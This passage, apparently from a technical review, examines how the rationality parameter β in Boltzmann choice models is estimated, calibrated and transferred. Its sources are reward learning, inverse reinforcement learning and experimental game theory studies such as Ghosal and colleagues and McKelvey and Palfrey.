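In another experiment, with 50 payoffs and up to 5,000 comparisons, Chen and Liu tested whether estimating β is better than fixing it at a wrong value. The error of the joint estimate fell towards zero with more answers. The error barely changed when they fixed β at 1 or 0.01, ten times too high or too low. The utility of $100,000 is 1 by convention, so fixing β at 1 produces an error of 0.9 at that payoff, however many answers the person gives. Fixing β at 0.01 produces a largest error of between 0.09 and 0.1, which is smaller than any in the table. A bad guess can therefore beat joint estimation when data are scarce, but more answers will not reduce its error.

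In a further comparison, requiring utility to rise with money and be concave reduced the number of answers needed. The limit on the slope made little difference because Chen and Liu had set it too high. They also prove that, with a fixed set of payoffs and varied questions, the error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of answers. However, their bound on the error is of little practical use because it grows exponentially with the largest β the researcher allows. The experiments allowed β up to 100, which multiplies the bound by about 10⁸⁷.

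Chen and Liu use the fitted curve to choose an investment portfolio. The response error has the same distribution for every portfolio, so the best portfolio depends only on the curve. β matters here because a wrong value would change the curve's shape, just as it changed the reward of holiday B.

### Estimating β from demonstrations

The reward and β can also be estimated together from demonstrations. Ramachandran and Amir had noted that their confidence parameter should strictly be a variable, and *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis, 2011) treats it as one. The paper keeps a choice model based on long-run values and places separate priors on the reward function and β. The prior on β is a gamma distribution, which allows any positive value but makes very large ones improbable.

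Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis's basic algorithm draws a candidate reward function and a candidate β from the priors. It then computes the long-run values and the probability of the agent's observed actions under that pair. If the new pair makes those actions more probable than the current pair does, it replaces the current pair. If it makes them half as probable, it replaces the current pair half the time. Over many rounds, the pairs show which combinations of reward and β are plausible given the priors and the data. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis also describe a version that estimates the rewards the agent collected along the way, but it requires a strong assumption about how those rewards vary.

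Ramachandran and Amir's score for a reward function has been criticized for omitting the usual division by a total over all available actions. The score is the exponential of β times the sum of the long-run values of the chosen actions. Without the division, it would be impossible to estimate β, because if the long-run values are positive, the score rises with β even when the agent acts at random. With the division, a higher β improves the score only if the agent tends to choose actions that are better than the alternatives.

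Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis report that their method accurately recovered the preferences of agents that acted suboptimally by their own standards. Its policies earned significantly more of the agent's own reward than the agent's behaviour did, and more than the policies from the other methods they tested. Ramachandran and Amir's method improved only slightly on whatever reward function it started from. Separating noise from preference makes it possible to outperform the demonstrator. For example, the person in the holiday example picks B over C 17% of the time, but a program that has learned the rewards would always pick C.

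The scale of the reward has to come from the prior on reward functions, and the general method does not specify the form of that prior. If the prior confines rewards to a known range, β can be interpreted relative to that range. If it allows rewards of any size, the way the product of β and the reward is split between them depends on the priors on both.

### Estimates of infinity and zero

Mistakes keep the estimate of β finite, but joint estimation can interpret some mistakes as preferences. Suppose the person in the holiday example, whose true β is 2.94, answers one question about each pair. If the researcher knows that B lies between A and C, there is a 63% chance that all three answers fit that order, and the estimate of β then has no upper limit. If the reward of B could be anything, the chance of this rises to 92%, because answers that would otherwise count as mistakes about B can fit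 a different reward for B.

Chen and Liu prove the general result that the estimate of β rises to the limit the researcher has set if some permitted utility curve agrees with every answer and strictly favours at least one of the chosen gambles. A fitted β of exactly 100 in their experiments would therefore reflect that limit.

A prior on β avoids a hard limit but has a similar effect when there is little data. In the earlier example of ten correct answers, each with a known reward difference of 1, the most plausible β is about 2.7 under a gamma prior with mean 2 (shape 2, scale 1) and about 5.8 under one with mean 10 (shape 2, scale 5). After 1,000 answers with 50 mistakes, the two estimates are 2.93 and 2.95.

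The estimate can also fall to zero for a person who is perfectly consistent. For example, a gambler might always prefer a 40% chance of $100,000 to $50,000 for certain. Under any concave utility curve, $50,000 is worth at least 0.5 and the gamble only 0.4. A second result of Chen and Liu is that β is zero if no permitted curve gives the chosen gambles a higher total expected utility than the rejected ones. The gambler's β would therefore be zero, the value for someone who answers at random. Chen and Liu suggest dropping some of the restrictions in such cases, and a sensible check is whether β then rises sharply.

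Other departures from the model also lower the estimate. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2026) notes that people may fail to notice small differences in utility, or may have several conflicting utilities. For example, a traveller may choose carefully every time, by price on some days and by comfort on others, but a model with one reward function will fit the inconsistency with a low β. The tutorial offers separate models for these cases. It also describes Gaussian processes, which give a prior over smooth functions, so the utility curve can be flexible and need not be concave.

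### Comparisons that cannot reveal the reward

Some sets of questions leave the reward undetermined even if the scale is fixed and the person never makes a mistake. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) studies utilities that are weighted sums of features, where the weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1, which fixes the scale. Suppose a person compares flats by size and cheapness, and one flat in every pair is both larger and cheaper. If they make no mistakes, they will always pick that flat, whether they care only about size or only about cheapness. No algorithm can learn the weights from such answers, however many it receives.

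The same comparisons can become informative when the person makes mistakes. Ge and colleagues cite a result by Zhu and co-authors that maximum likelihood recovers the weights if answers follow the Bradley-Terry model and the pairs vary enough, with an error that shrinks as answers accumulate. They extend this result to a wider class of noise models. In such models, choice rates depend on the size of each utility difference. Suppose one flat is better by 0.5 on size and 0.1 on cheapness, and the person picks it 73% of the time. If β is 3, the utility difference must be about 0.33, which puts a weight of 0.58 on size.

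Ge and colleagues assume that the noise distribution is known. If β is unknown, the 73% fits a β of 2 for a person who cares only about size, a β of 10 for one who cares only about cheapness, and any β in between for one who cares about both. A second pair with the differences reversed is enough to determine β. If the person picks the better flat in that pair 69% of the time, the log-odds for the two pairs add up to 1.8. The weights sum to 1, so the two utility differences add up to 0.6, and β is 1.8 divided by 0.6, or 3.

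This calculation depends heavily on the exact form of the choice model. A person who notices that one flat is better in every respect will probably pick it nearly every time, even if the difference in utility is small, so the rates would be close to 100% for reasons unrelated to the weights. Questions that force a trade-off between size and cheapness provide evidence that depends less on the model.

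A researcher who can choose the questions can create such trade-offs deliberately. Ge and colleagues describe an algorithm that works like a binary search. Each question splits the remaining range of possible weights roughly in half, so the number of questions grows slowly with the precision required. The researcher must construct options with the necessary features, and some of those options may not look realistic.

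If the person makes mistakes, the algorithm repeats each question and takes the majority answer. Choosing enough repeats requires knowing how often the person would pick the better of two barely different options, which depends on β in the Bradley-Terry model. For small differences, halving β roughly quadruples the number of repeats needed.

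## Calibrating on rewards the person has been told to pursue

In a calibration task, the person is given a known reward to pursue, so a researcher can estimate β without setting the scale of an unknown reward by convention. Ghosal and colleagues then keep that β while learning an unknown reward. They compared this method with the usual default of β = 1, first in simulations and then in a study with seven people.

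### Fitting β to a known reward

Under the Boltzmann choice model, the logarithm of the probability that a person picks option c is

β · r(c) − log [sum of exp(β · r(c′)) over all options c′]

The researcher wrote the reward r and knows which options were available, so β is the only unknown. Summing this expression over all the answers gives a curve in β with at most one peak, and the fitted β is the point where the curve peaks.

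The slope of the curve is the reward the person actually collected minus the average reward the model predicts at that β, so the curve peaks where the two are equal. In an emergency stop, for example, a person sees a robot's planned route and picks where it should stop. If the possible stopping points are worth 0, 1 and 2, random stops would average 1 and perfect stops 2. A person whose stops average 1.5 has a fitted β of about 0.83.

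*Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023) states as a theorem that, with only two options, β equals the log-odds of choosing one over the other divided by their known reward difference. Demonstrations are more complicated because the person makes a choice at every move. The probability of a move depends on its long-run value, which also depends on β because the person's later moves will be noisy too. β is still the only unknown, so a computer can search for it directly.

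A question about two options is most informative about β when the person answers it correctly about 92% of the time. People make almost no mistakes on much easier questions and answer much harder ones almost at random. Even if every question were this difficult, 20 answers would leave a standard error of about a third of β, and 100 answers about 15%. A short calibration can therefore distinguish a β of 0.1 from a β of 1, but not a β of 1 from a β of 1.3.

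### The gridworld experiments

Ghosal and colleagues ran their simulations on a 10-by-10 grid of coloured tiles. An agent moves towards a goal in the bottom-right corner, and each tile gives a reward that depends on its colour. There are four colours, so a reward function is a list of four numbers. The researchers consider only lists in which the squares of the numbers sum to 1. They use 1,000 lists to represent this set, few enough for a computer to update the probability of every one after each answer.

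The fixed length helps set the scale, because the fitted β applies to a new reward only if that reward has the same length as the calibration rewards.

A simulated person first answered five questions for each of four random calibration rewards, giving 20 answers for fitting β. The algorithm then asked five questions about a new reward and estimated this reward by averaging the candidate reward functions, weighted by their probability. Its score was the regret, the share of the achievable improvement over random moves that an agent loses by following this estimate. A regret of 0 means the estimate was as useful as the true reward, and a regret of 1 means the agent did no better than moving at random.

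The researchers repeated this for demonstrations, comparisons of two routes and emergency stops. In each case they compared the fitted β with the default of 1 and with an "oracle" that used the true β. When the simulated people were much noisier than β = 1 implies, the fitted β gave far lower regret than the default and almost the same results as the oracle. When they were less noisy than β = 1 implies, the default did little harm.

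The average error of the fitted β was 0.054 for demonstrations, 0.06 for comparisons and 0.048 for stops. Ghosal and colleagues call this highly accurate, but they do not state the true values of β. If the fits used 20 comparisons, an error of 0.06 is plausible for a β of 0.2 or less, but implausibly small for a β of 1 unless errors in opposite directions cancelled. The method does not need such precision to beat a default β that is wrong by a factor of ten.

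Regret also doesn't measure one kind of error that a low β causes. The estimated colour rewards were further from the true ones with the default β than with the fitted β, even where the default underestimated β. A low β leaves many reward functions plausible, and averaging them shrinks the estimate towards zero. An estimate with the right proportions but half the right length has a squared error of 0.25 but zero regret, because the best route is the same. The shrinkage matters if someone later weighs the reward against a penalty of fixed size.

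### People with systematic biases

Real people do not only make random mistakes. Ghosal and colleagues simulated three kinds of bias that the learning algorithm did not know about:

- A person with myopia discounts future rewards too heavily.
- A person with extremal bias gives too much weight to the most intense moments of a route.
- An optimistic person plans as though good outcomes were more likely than they are, and a pessimistic person does the reverse.

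The simulated people followed the Boltzmann formula with β = 1 but applied it to these distorted values. The oracle in this experiment was given the exact form of the bias.

A lower β can compensate for part of a bias. Suppose a myopic person halves the value of a reward for every step of delay. A tile worth 1 that is three steps away is worth only 0.125 to them. An algorithm that doesn't discount would treat the person's weak preference for the tile as noise and fit a β of 0.125. But the same person values a tile worth 0.5 that is one step away at 0.25, so they tend to prefer it to the better tile, which no positive β can explain.

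For demonstrations, the fitted β gave lower regret than the default under myopia and extremal bias, and the same was true in a simple driving simulator. With both biases combined, regret was 0.37 with the default, 0.11 with the fitted β and 0.05 with the oracle, with standard errors of about 0.1. Fitting did not help under optimism, and regret rose as the optimism or pessimism grew stronger. For myopic people, fitting also helped substantially with comparisons, although even the oracle could recover the reward only when the myopia was fairly mild. With stops, the improvement was slight and not statistically significant.

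Ghosal and colleagues found two reasons for the failures. Under extreme optimism or pessimism, no combination of reward function and β came close to reproducing the person's behaviour, and the fitted β also varied more between reward functions. The Boltzmann model could reproduce extremely myopic behaviour well, but it did so equally well with almost every reward function, so the algorithm could not identify the right one. Even if a calibrated model closely fits the person's choices, the reward learned afterwards may therefore be wrong.

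Fitting β helped partly because the default was too high for these people. For myopic demonstrations, lowering the default from 1 to 0.5 made it perform nearly as well as the fitted β, while raising it to 5 widened the gap.

### How far a low guess is safe

Ghosal and colleagues give three propositions to explain why underestimating β did less harm than overestimating it. The proofs support them to different degrees.

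According to one proposition, if a person never makes a mistake, the true reward is a maximum-likelihood estimate whatever β the algorithm assumes, so underestimating β would do no harm. The proof leaves out the sum in the Boltzmann formula, and with it the claim is not generally true. In a counterexample, one of two routes has an extra step on red and the other has an extra step on blue. If red is worth 0.8 and blue 0.6, a person who never makes a mistake picks the red route. At an assumed β of 1, the true reward gives that choice a probability of 55%. A reward of 0.6 for red and −0.8 for blue has the same length and gives it 80%, so the true reward is not the maximum-likelihood estimate.

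The claim holds at β = 0, where every reward fits equally well, and in the limit of infinite β, where all rewards that rank the chosen route first fit equally well. In between, the algorithm favours rewards that make the person's choices look easy. With many questions whose feature differences point equally in all directions, these distortions cancel and the estimated reward has the right proportions. If the questions are few or their feature differences are unevenly spread, the estimate can still be wrong, even for a person who chooses perfectly.

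Another proposition is that the algorithm becomes more confident as the assumed β rises, but the proof covers only the cases where β is zero or extremely large. In between, confidence usually rises, but it can also fall. Suppose two candidate rewards both rate the chosen option above the alternative, one by 1 and the other by 0.1. The choice is 1.39 times as likely under the first reward as under the second at β = 1, but almost equally likely under both at β = 100.

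According to the last proposition, which is the most useful, when a person makes a mistake, the upper limit on the probability of that choice under the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. For a choice worth 0.2 less than the best option, the limit is about 82% at β = 1 and 2% at β = 20. With three or more options, the probability itself can rise a little before it falls, as in Helzner's result about second-best options. The low limit at high β explains the harm done by overestimating β.

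In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) found a similar asymmetry with another learning algorithm. They simulated experts at four values of β, from random to optimal, and trained the algorithm on each expert while assuming each of the four values in turn. They repeated this 30 times with 1, 7 and 15 demonstrations. With few demonstrations, the algorithm did best when it assumed a lower β than the true one, and overall a slight underestimate was better than an overestimate. A low β gives the prior more influence, which helps when there is little data. In their main experiments, they gave the algorithm the β that had generated the demonstrations and left estimating it to future work.

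An error in β hardly matters when the algorithm knows the person's exact choice probabilities and rewards can take any size. The learned rewards can then compensate for the error, as the taxi drivers' weights did in the maximum-entropy model. Under these assumptions, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that an algorithm with the wrong β still learns a reward that ranks policies in the right order, and *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) also concludes that the model tolerates any error in β. The algorithm in the gridworld could not compensate in this way because it had five answers and rewards of fixed length.

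### Choosing what kind of feedback to ask for

An algorithm that picks its own questions uses β twice, first to predict which question will be most informative and then to interpret the answer. When Ghosal and colleagues gave the three kinds of feedback they studied the same β, demonstrations were the most informative at high values and comparisons at low ones. A demonstration is a choice among all possible routes, so it offers more information than a comparison, but only if the person chooses carefully.

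They explain the reversal with a small artificial example in which only a few options reveal much about the reward. There are two equally plausible reward functions and 22 options. One option is worth 1 under the first reward function and −1 under the second, and another has these values reversed. The remaining 20 are worth 0.2 or −0.2. At β = 1, a free choice among all 22 gives about 0.09 bits of information on average, because the person usually picks one of the 20 options that reveal little. A comparison of the two extreme options gives about 0.47 bits. When there are many possible reward functions, a comparison may ask about options that do not matter to this person. A careful person's demonstration shows the options that do, so demonstrations are more informative at high β.

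The researchers then gave their simulated people a different β for each kind of feedback: 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for stops. The default algorithm assumed 1 for all three. They tested every combination of the true and default values for choosing questions and for interpreting answers. In this test, knowing the true β mattered more for choosing questions than for interpreting answers.

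The default algorithm treated comparisons as ten times noisier than they were and demonstrations as ten times more reliable. Suppose two equally plausible reward functions disagree about which of two routes is better, and the routes' rewards differ by 0.1. Comparing the routes provides 0.16 bits at the true β of 10, but an algorithm that assumes a β of 1 calculates about 0.002 bits and will almost always request something else. Underestimating β for comparisons did little harm after the algorithm had received the answers, but it kept the algorithm from requesting them.

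Another test assumed a β of 10 for all three kinds of feedback, when the true values were 1 for demonstrations, 0.5 for comparisons and 0.1 for stops. The algorithm still mostly asked for demonstrations, rightly, but gave them far too much weight, so the true β mattered most for interpreting the answers. When comparisons were the most reliable kind and the assumed β was again too high for all three, the true β mattered both for choosing what to ask for and for interpreting the answers.

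The advice to err on the low side is therefore incomplete for an algorithm that chooses between kinds of feedback, because lowering β equally for all of them leaves their relative reliability wrong. In the main test, the true ratio of β for comparisons to β for demonstrations was 100 to 1, while any single default implies 1 to 1. The results also count against always starting with demonstrations and then refining the reward with comparisons, as Palan and colleagues did, because noisy demonstrations may be less informative from the start.

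### The study with seven people

Ghosal and colleagues also tested calibration on seven people aged 21 to 58, using the same kind of coloured grid. The screen showed the reward for each colour. The researchers deliberately made demonstrations harder than comparisons. For demonstrations, participants used the arrow keys to steer an agent that moved six steps per second and kept moving in its last direction if they pressed nothing. For comparisons, they had unlimited time, and the screen showed both routes and the number of steps each spent on each colour.

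Each person gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. The researchers estimated β from the answers for four of the reward functions, then used that β to learn the fifth from the answers given for it. Repeating this for every reward function gave 35 trials.

The fitted β gave lower regret than the default of 1 for demonstrations (p = 0.02) and for an algorithm that chose between demonstrations and comparisons (p = 0.0001). The difference was not significant for comparisons alone (p = 0.34). Participants answered the comparisons almost perfectly, so the default underestimated β, but the simulations had suggested that underestimating it does little harm.

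The study is small, and its design favoured calibration. The awkward controls ensured that one β would not suit both kinds of feedback. The 35 trials came from seven people, so a significance test that treats trials from the same person as independent would overstate the evidence. Everyone gave all 25 demonstrations before the comparisons, so practice may have improved their comparisons. Participants could also have answered the comparisons by multiplying the step counts by the colour rewards, so their near-perfect record may be a poor guide to judgements that have no formula.

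The test also used stated rewards. The algorithm was not given the fifth reward function, but the participants had it on the screen. The study therefore shows that β estimated on some stated rewards helps the algorithm learn another, but not whether β is the same when people act on their own preferences.

### Getting the reward into a person's head

Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments assume they can "incept" a calibration reward into a person's head, and say they chose the method for simplicity over practicality. Coloured tiles with point values make this assumption easy to meet, but asking annotators to judge essays only on brevity would make it harder. An annotator might mark down a short essay for being clumsy, and the calibration would count that as noise, so the fitted β would be too low. They suggest instead fitting β while averaging over unknown rewards, which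 would again require a convention about the size of the reward.

The paper cites a driving-simulator study, *MIND MELD* (Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and colleagues, 2022), as evidence that calibration can work in some settings. Participants watched a simulated car drive and turned a steering wheel to show how it should have steered. The researchers recorded 16 drives for calibration, including four for practice. A planning program computed the correct steering at every moment, so the researchers could measure each person's errors exactly.

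They trained a neural network on 76 participants instead of fitting a β. The network describes each person's style with a short list of numbers and predicts the difference between that person's steering and the correct steering. The numbers correlated with how far people over- or under-corrected and how early or late they reacted. The network can reverse a consistent error, such as always turning too late, whereas a β could only treat it as noise.

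For 42 new participants, the corrections improved the steering labels by 37.6%. Cars trained on the corrected labels reached their goal 2.1 times as often as cars trained on the raw labels with DAgger, a standard method. The advantage was larger for people who reacted late. This is good evidence that a person's errors on tasks with known answers can help interpret their feedback on a similar task, but weaker evidence for calibrating β. The goal was to drive to an orange ball without hitting anything, which takes no effort to adopt. The participants were mostly students, and the researchers assumed that each person's style stays constant.

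Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF-Blender*, propose studying calibration more broadly. They expect feedback quality to vary with the kind of feedback, the task, the stage of training, and the person's knowledge and mental effort. They built an interface that can collect ratings, comparisons, corrections and demonstrations in one experiment so that researchers can measure these effects, but they report no calibration results.

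Calibration has not become a standard step in learning from several kinds of feedback. In *MAVRL*, Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) combine demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stops from simulated people in one model. They write that this removes the need to weight each kind by hand. However, their choice models for demonstrations and comparisons still contain a β that training does not update, so choosing β still sets the weights.

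## Whether an estimate from one task holds in another

Calibration is useful only if the fitted β still applies when the person turns to a task whose reward is unknown. One obstacle is that β is expressed per unit of reward. Suppose a person picks the better of two options 88% of the time when the options differ by 2 points. The log-odds are about 2, so β is about 1 per point. If all payoffs become ten times larger and the person still picks the better option 88% of the time, the difference is 20 points and β is about 0.1 per point. With the old β of 1, the predicted log-odds would be 20, or about one mistake in 500 million choices.

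Dividing β by ten is correct if the researcher has only relabelled the payoffs, so that ten new points are worth one old point. If the payoffs are really ten times larger, the person may take more care, and β per point could fall by less than a factor of ten or not at all, which the formula cannot predict.

A coefficient for payoffs in cents must be multiplied by 100 for payoffs in dollars, because a difference of 10 cents becomes 0.1 dollars and the product of the coefficient and the difference has to stay the same. This conversion is easy to get backwards. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013), in *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, write that the coefficient must be divided by 100. The error did not affect their results, since they converted all payoffs to cents before fitting.

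Even when the units are correct, an estimate of β from one task may not hold in another. The range of payoffs matters, because a person who can tell 2 points from 4 may not notice the difference between 1,002 and 1,004. The new task may also be harder to judge, the person may have had more practice at one of the tasks, and higher pay may make them more attentive. A value of β holds in the new task only if these conditions stay the same or their effects happen to cancel.

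### Precision in laboratory games

Experimental economists have estimated the same coefficient in many games with known cash payoffs, so its values can be compared across tasks. In a game, the reward for an option depends on what the other player does. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is the best reply to the other's. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, replaced best replies with noisy ones. In a quantal response equilibrium, each player follows the Boltzmann choice model, and the reward of an option is its expected payoff given the other player's choice probabilities. Economists call β the precision parameter and write it as λ.

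One of McKelvey and Palfrey's examples is a game that Jack Ochs had studied. They converted all payoffs to 1982 US cents. Two players each choose between two options. Player 1 wins about 1.11 cents if both pick their first option and about 0.28 cents if both pick their second. If the choices differ, player 2 wins about 1.11 cents. In the Nash equilibrium, player 1 picks the first option 50% of the time and player 2 picks it 20% of the time. In the quantal response equilibrium with β = 1.85 per US cent, these figures are 62% and 38%.

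Turocy (2016), in *Doing statistical game theory*, reproduced their estimates for four successive blocks of play. He also tried a quicker method, which computes each option's average payoff against the observed choice rates and fits β using those payoffs. The last two columns of the table give the same kind of estimate for each player separately, calculated by dividing the log-odds of the player's choices by the difference in average payoff.

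| Periods | Player 1 picks first option | Player 2 picks first option | β, equilibrium method | β, payoff method | β from player 1 alone | β from player 2 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 52.7% | 36.6% | 1.85 | 1.01 | 0.5 | 9.1 |
| 17–32 | 57.3% | 39.3% | 1.57 | 1.52 | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| 33–48 | 61.0% | 30.2% | 3.31 | 3.34 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| 49–52 | 45.5% | 28.5% | effectively infinite | 0 | −1.5 | −9.2 |

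The estimate of β roughly doubled between the second and third blocks with either method, which is consistent with players improving with practice. Applying an estimate from the first 32 periods to the next 16 would have overstated the players' noise by a factor of about two.

The first and last rows are harder to interpret. In the first block, the two players' choices imply values of β that differ by a factor of almost 20, so the joint estimate falls between them and describes neither player. Player 2's options differed by only 0.06 cents on average, so a modest preference for one of them, for any reason, produces a very large β. By the third block, the two players' values of β agree with each other and with the estimates from both methods.

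In the last block, both players chose the less profitable option more than half the time, so the payoff method estimates β at zero, the value for random choice. The equilibrium method gives an effectively infinite β for the same data because the observed rates are closer to the Nash equilibrium than to any noisier equilibrium on the curve it searches. The infinite value is not evidence that the players had stopped making mistakes.

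Small samples alone could lead two laboratories to report very different coefficients for identical players. Turocy simulated 100 experiments on the Ochs game, each with 50 plays by two players whose true β was 1.5. The equilibrium method's estimates averaged 1.50, but they ranged from 0 to 5.17, and half fell outside the range from 1.05 to 1.88. The payoff method's estimates averaged 1.35. When he set the true value to 0.25, at least a quarter of the estimates were zero and the highest was 2.08. He presents that run as a test of another game, but his code reuses the Ochs payoffs.

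### The same unit in different games

McKelvey and Palfrey also fitted games by Barry O'Neill, with four options for each player, and by Amnon Rapoport and Richard Boebel, with five. In both games one player wins what the other loses. The table gives the estimates that Turocy reports and the gap between the best and worst payoff. The last column is the product of the two, which is the log-odds that a player would choose the best payoff over the worst if they could pick between them directly.

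| Game | β per cent | Gap between best and worst payoff | β per payoff range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ochs, periods 1–16 | 1.85 | 1.11 cents | 2.1 |
| Ochs, periods 33–48 | 3.31 | 1.11 cents | 3.7 |
| O'Neill | 1.3 | 9.13 cents | 11.9 |
| Rapoport and Boebel | 0.25 | 11.41 cents | 2.9 |

With payoffs measured in cents, the estimate of β is 1.85 in the Ochs game and 0.25 in Rapoport and Boebel's. A researcher who used the Ochs estimate for Rapoport and Boebel's game would therefore overestimate β more than sevenfold. Rescaling by the payoff range would remove most of that error, giving 0.18. But the same rescaling would predict 0.23 for O'Neill's game, where the estimate is 1.3. The ranking of the games also depends on the unit, since O'Neill's players look noisier than Ochs's if payoffs are measured in cents, but at least three times more precise if payoffs are measured relative to their range.

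Not all of these differences come from the players. Different people played each game, in different laboratories. In all three games, an opponent who plays close to the Nash equilibrium leaves a player almost indifferent between several options, so small departures from equilibrium can change the estimate a lot, as they did for player 2 in the Ochs game. We therefore cannot tell from the table why β varied, but expressing payoffs in the same currency was not enough to make it constant.

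A good fit in one game is also weak evidence that the coefficient measures something stable. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) prove in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* that quantal response equilibrium can reproduce any pattern of choices in any single game if the researcher can choose the distribution of the errors, even under strong restrictions on that distribution. The Boltzmann version is less flexible because it fixes the distribution and leaves only β free, so it could not fit both players in the first Ochs block. A stricter test is to hold β fixed and predict choices in a game that was not used to estimate it.

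### Predicting games left out of the fit

Wright and Leyton-Brown ran such a test on 13,863 choices in 142 two-player games from ten published studies. Some studies paid participants a fixed number of cents per point, while in five others each point gave a 1% chance of a cash prize. On average a point was worth between 1 and 10 cents depending on the study, so a β per point could have differed tenfold between studies for that reason alone. Wright and Leyton-Brown converted all payoffs to expected cents. This treats a small chance of a prize as equal to its average value in cash, which people may not do.

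They split the games into ten parts, estimated each model's parameters on nine parts and scored its predictions on the tenth. They repeated this for every part and for ten different splits. Each model's score was the probability it assigned to the choices people made.

Quantal response equilibrium and another model with noisy choices did better than two models of limited reasoning on five data sets and worse on five others, including the pooled data. The best of the five established models combined noisy choices with limited reasoning. In that model, level-0 players choose at random, level-1 players respond noisily to level-0 players, and level-2 players respond noisily to what they believe level-1 players do. Levels 1 and 2 each have their own β, and a third β describes how reliable level-2 players believe level-1 players to be.

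On the pooled data, with payoffs measured in cents, the typical estimates of β were 0.16 for level 1, 0.56 for level 2 and 0.05 for level 2's belief about level 1. If two options differ by 10 cents, a level-1 player would pick the better one 83% of the time and a level-2 player 99.6% of the time, but level-2 players would expect level-1 players to pick it only 62% of the time. Wright and Leyton-Brown suspect that the 0.05 does not describe a real belief. Level-2 players may also expect some opponents to choose at random, and a model that leaves out such opponents can account for this only through a low β.

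An estimated 32% of players were level-0, and they affect the model much as a lapse rate does. A model without them would need a lower β for everyone to fit the same choices. An estimate of β therefore depends on the model as well as the task, and using this model's 0.56 in a plain Boltzmann model would greatly overestimate how reliable people are.

Wright and Leyton-Brown recommend a version of the model with only two parameters, one β shared by all players and the average depth of reasoning. It predicted the held-out games significantly better than the original five-parameter version. Here a single β did carry over to new games, which is the most encouraging result in this literature for transferring an estimate.

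The test was still easy because Wright and Leyton-Brown spread each study's games evenly over the ten parts, so the model had usually seen other games from the same laboratory, with the same pay scheme and often the same participants. They never left out a whole study. In the original five-parameter model, the estimates of β varied between studies, and some studies barely determined them, although the pooled data gave precise values. That precision comes from the amount of data, not from agreement between studies, so it gives little idea of how far off the pooled value would be in an eleventh study.

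They do show that a parameter carried over as a default can be far from the value the data support. Colin Camerer and co-authors suggested 1.5 as the average number of reasoning steps, calling it an "omnibus guess", and later papers often cited it as an established finding. On the pooled data, Wright and Leyton-Brown put the value between 0.70 and 0.76 with more than 99% probability. Only one of the ten studies supported 1.5, and in the four games with the most options the typical estimate was 0.22.

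### The same people on three learning tasks

Comparisons between games mix differences between tasks with differences between people. Eckstein, Master and colleagues (2022) separated the two in *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context* by giving the same 291 participants, aged 8 to 30, three learning tasks each in one session. Participants had to learn from feedback which choices were rewarded. The tasks differed in how random the feedback was and in whether the right choice changed during the task.

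The researchers fitted reinforcement learning models to each person's choices in each task. These models estimate each option's value and update the estimate after every result. The learning rate sets the size of the updates, and a decision-noise parameter, the counterpart of 1/β, sets how closely choices follow the estimated values. Some of the models also included forgetting.

Decision noise carried over between tasks better than the other parameters. It changed with age in a similar way in the three tasks, and a person's noise in one task helped predict their noise in another. The agreement was still significantly below the highest level the method could detect. Learning rates and forgetting showed no evidence of carrying over, and in some cases their age trends ran in opposite directions across tasks.

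This suggests that someone who is noisier than average in one task is likely to be noisier than average in the next, but it does not imply that their β is the same in both. The ordering of people by noisiness is also only partly stable, and it would be harder to preserve among adult annotators, who are more alike than a mix of children and adults.

β is also harder to interpret in learning tasks because it multiplies the person's own value estimates, whose size depends on the learning rate. Suppose all values start at zero and an option then gives a reward of 1. A person with a learning rate of 0.1 and a β of 10 prefers that option with log-odds of 1, and so does a person with a learning rate of 0.5 and a β of 2. Later choices can distinguish the two people, but with few trials an error in the estimated learning rate will partly turn into an error in β. If the learning rate changes from task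 to task, the fitted β can change even if the person is equally careful in each.

### The same simulated person with different rewards

Ghosal and colleagues tested whether a fitted β depends on the reward function the person is pursuing. They again used their simulated people with systematic biases, because a simulation lets researchers change the reward while holding everything else fixed.

To remove sampling error, they used each simulated person's exact choice probabilities instead of demonstrations. For each reward function on their list, they found the β whose Boltzmann probabilities were closest to the person's in Kullback–Leibler divergence, then computed the variance of the resulting values. A low variance means that a β fitted on one reward would work for another.

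The variance was uniformly low for myopic people and higher for optimists and pessimists. A β calibrated on one reward would therefore have predicted an optimist's behaviour under another reward less accurately than a myopic person's.

Low variance in the fitted β did not ensure that the algorithm could learn the reward. When myopic people valued a reward a tenth as much with each further step of delay, the fitted β hardly varied, but learning with it did worse than learning with full knowledge of the bias. For people who overweight intense moments, the variance was low at every strength of the bias, and lowest at settings where learning with the fitted β also did worse than learning with full knowledge.

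A person who ignores the reward and moves at random has a fitted β of exactly zero under every reward function. The estimate has zero variance and the fit is perfect, but the person's choices reveal nothing about what they want. β must be stable across rewards for its value to transfer, but a researcher also needs to check that different rewards would have led to visibly different choices.

The analysis changed only the relative value of the four colours. The grid, the length of the reward vector and the kind of behaviour stayed the same, so a low variance does not imply that the same β would hold in another task. Myopia is a reason to expect that it would not. The myopic person who behaved as if β were 0.125 towards a tile three steps away would behave as if it were 0.5 towards a tile one step away. If a researcher estimated β on a small grid and used it on a larger one, where good tiles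 are further away, the estimate would be too high even though the person's bias had not changed.

### What to carry over

The numerical value of β is the hardest thing to transfer between tasks. Evidence from games supports reusing a value for new questions of the same kind, asked of similar people under the same pay scheme and with the same choice model. Under other conditions, estimates can differ widely. Across the three games that McKelvey and Palfrey fitted, with payoffs measured in cents, the highest β was between six and thirteen times the lowest, depending on which of the first three blocks of the Ochs game one uses. Rescaling by the payoff range reduced the ratio to between four and seven. A researcher who has to borrow a value could centre a prior on it, make the prior wide enough to cover at least this much variation, and narrow it with even a short calibration in the new task.

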